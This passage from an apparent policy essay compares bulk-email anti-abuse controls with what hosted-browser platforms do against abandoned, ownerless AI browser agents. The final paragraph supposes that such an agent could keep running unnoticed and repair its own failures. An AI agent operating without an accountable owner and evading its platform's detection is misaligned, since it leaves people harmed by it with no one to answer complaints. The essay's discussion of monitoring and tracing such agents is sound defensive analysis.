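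These messages still pass the technical checks. Keepnet, which sells security training, examined 27 of them. Twenty-two passed DMARC, a test of whether a message really comes from the domain it displays, and the other five neither passed nor failed.

Kaspersky's *Recursive credential phishing for ESPs* explains that phishers mostly use hijacked accounts because providers check new customers rigorously and consider established senders reliable. Several of the administrators who wrote to Krebs doubted that SendGrid checked anyone very carefully. If Kaspersky is right, though, vetting has worked well enough that stealing an old account is easier than opening a new one. An abandoned agent already has an old account in good standing, so it doesn't need to steal or open one.

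An attacker can also break into the provider, where customers' precautions don't help. In September, an intruder gained access to 120 customer accounts at Brevo, by the company's first count, and sent phishing emails to their subscribers. Greig (2026) reports in *Multiple crypto companies warn customers of phishing emails after alleged provider breach* that the messages came from the customers' real domains. Web automation platforms face the same risk. Alaa reports in *Apify Breach Exposes Customer Emails, Billing Data and 2FA Codes* that an attacker gained access to customer data at Apify in November, and that Apify replaced every customer's API token.

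### The controls email companies use

Email providers are "at the mercy of their worst clients' worst practices", according to *Vetting Best Common Practices* (2011), which MAAWG (now M3AAWG) still recommends. It lists questions to ask before a customer sends anything, covering who runs the company, how long it has existed, how it got its mailing list and who reads complaints sent to its abuse address. An ownerless agent would struggle to answer many of these, particularly the one about who reads complaints.

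The provider should also ask which competitors the customer has used and why it left. MAAWG treats a history of many providers as a warning sign, along with any indication that the customer changed its infrastructure to escape a blocklist. Hosted-browser companies could ask the same question, which would give one company's refusal more weight at the next. Customers may lie, but an email provider can check their answers against the public reputation of their old addresses. A browser customer who has always used the platform's addresses and keys leaves no such record.

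A customer who passes may then send a trial mailing to a random part of its list. MAAWG advises that a trial with fewer than 10,000 recipients may not give statistically meaningful results. The provider compares complaints, undeliverable messages and unsubscribe requests with those of similar customers before it lifts the limit.

Mailbox providers also encourage a slow start, because they distrust a domain with no history. M3AAWG recommends building up volume over about six weeks. After that, the email service should watch for logins from unusual places, sudden changes in content and volume more than 40% above normal.

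M3AAWG wants providers to sign each message twice, once with their own domain and once with the customer's. A customer without a domain should get its own subdomain of the provider's domain. Receivers can then judge each customer separately even in a shared pool, and a customer who moves to another provider can keep its good reputation.

Bulk email services receive spam complaints through feedback loops, which have no real counterpart in hosted browsers. When somebody marks a message as spam, many mailbox providers automatically send a copy to the service that sent it, usually in a standard machine-readable format. The service can identify the customer from the identifiers in the message, remove the complainer from the customer's list, and suspend the customer if complaints continue. M3AAWG's *Recommendations for Handling Senders Complaint Issues* warns that high complaint rates can stop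 a service's mail from reaching inboxes, so the service has a commercial reason to read the complaints.

People can also report abuse manually. Twilio provides an abuse address for SendGrid and promises to ban customers immediately if it finds them phishing. In 2020, however, several of Krebs's readers said their reports had gone unanswered, and one said SendGrid's mail system had rejected a forwarded phishing email.

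There is little evidence of how well each control works. M3AAWG's guidance describes its members' practices but doesn't measure the results. The SendGrid case suggests that controls can reduce abuse for a while and move some of it to other companies, but six years later criminals are still sending phishing emails through SendGrid.

### How far the comparison holds

Hosted-browser companies have copied the parts of this system that help get their traffic accepted, but much less of the part that handles complaints.

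| Control in bulk email | Hosted browsers today |
|---|---|
| Review of new customers | Scrapfly says it reviews everyone. Browserbase's sales team sees customers on the largest plan. |
| Limits that rise with a good record | Limits mostly depend on the price of the plan. |
| Signature naming the company | OpenAI and Cloudflare sign by default, and AWS offers it as a setting. |
| Identifier for each customer | Kernel's customers can sign with their own keys. Elsewhere this is rare. |
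| Address for complaints | AWS has a public form. Browserbase has only general support. |
| Automatic complaint reports | No platform appears to receive them. |

Gradual limits would be hard to apply to cloud browsers because a browser session can do far more harm than an email. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spammer wants to email 1,000,000 people and each message does one cent of harm on average, or $10,000 in total. If the provider allows a trial of 10,000 messages, 0.5% of recipients complain, and the provider closes the account after 50 complaints, the spammer does $100 of harm. Now suppose a thief has the passwords to 20 shop accounts and can steal $500 through each, also $10,000 in total. A trial of 20 browser sessions would be enough to steal all of it. A limit of two sessions would cut the loss to $1,000 but make the trial nearly useless to honest customers.

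A hosted-browser company could instead bar new customers from logging in and paying until they had built up a good record. OpenAI's Cloud browser briefly had a restriction like this, but it applied to all users regardless of their record.

Complaints about cloud browsers also take longer to arrive than complaints about email. A recipient can report spam within minutes, but a shop may not learn of a disputed card payment for weeks, and by then it may have nothing that identifies the browser session.

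A platform that signs its requests could trace a complaint to the session that caused it. The site would store the signature with each order and return it with any complaint, and the platform would look it up in its own logs, much as an email company looks up a customer number. The platform would need to add a random value to each signature, since two customers who opened the same page in the same second might otherwise produce identical ones. The site would learn nothing about the customer from the signature, which would avoid most of the privacy objection to public identifiers. This method would not work for unsigned sessions, because the site would have no signature to return.

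Someone would also have to settle on a format and persuade sites to send the reports. In email, a few large mailbox providers receive much of the world's mail, so a bulk email service can learn a lot from a few feedback loops. The nearest equivalents on the web are bot-protection companies such as Cloudflare and HUMAN, which already check signatures for many sites and could pass complaints back to the browser platforms. M3AAWG also publishes anti-abuse guidance for hosting and cloud companies, which would be a more natural starting point for these platforms than its email rules.

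Even a good complaint system would be less effective against ownerless agents than against spam. Unwanted newsletters annoy people even when they do no harm, so an abandoned mailing list keeps producing complaints. Its addresses also stop working as people change jobs and close their mailboxes, and the provider can tell from the rising number of undeliverable messages that nobody is maintaining the list. An abandoned browser agent may show similar signs when its saved logins expire or the sites it uses close, and a platform could treat months of failed logins as a reason to phone the customer. But an agent that only reads public pages may never fail, and a capable one could repair most failures itself.
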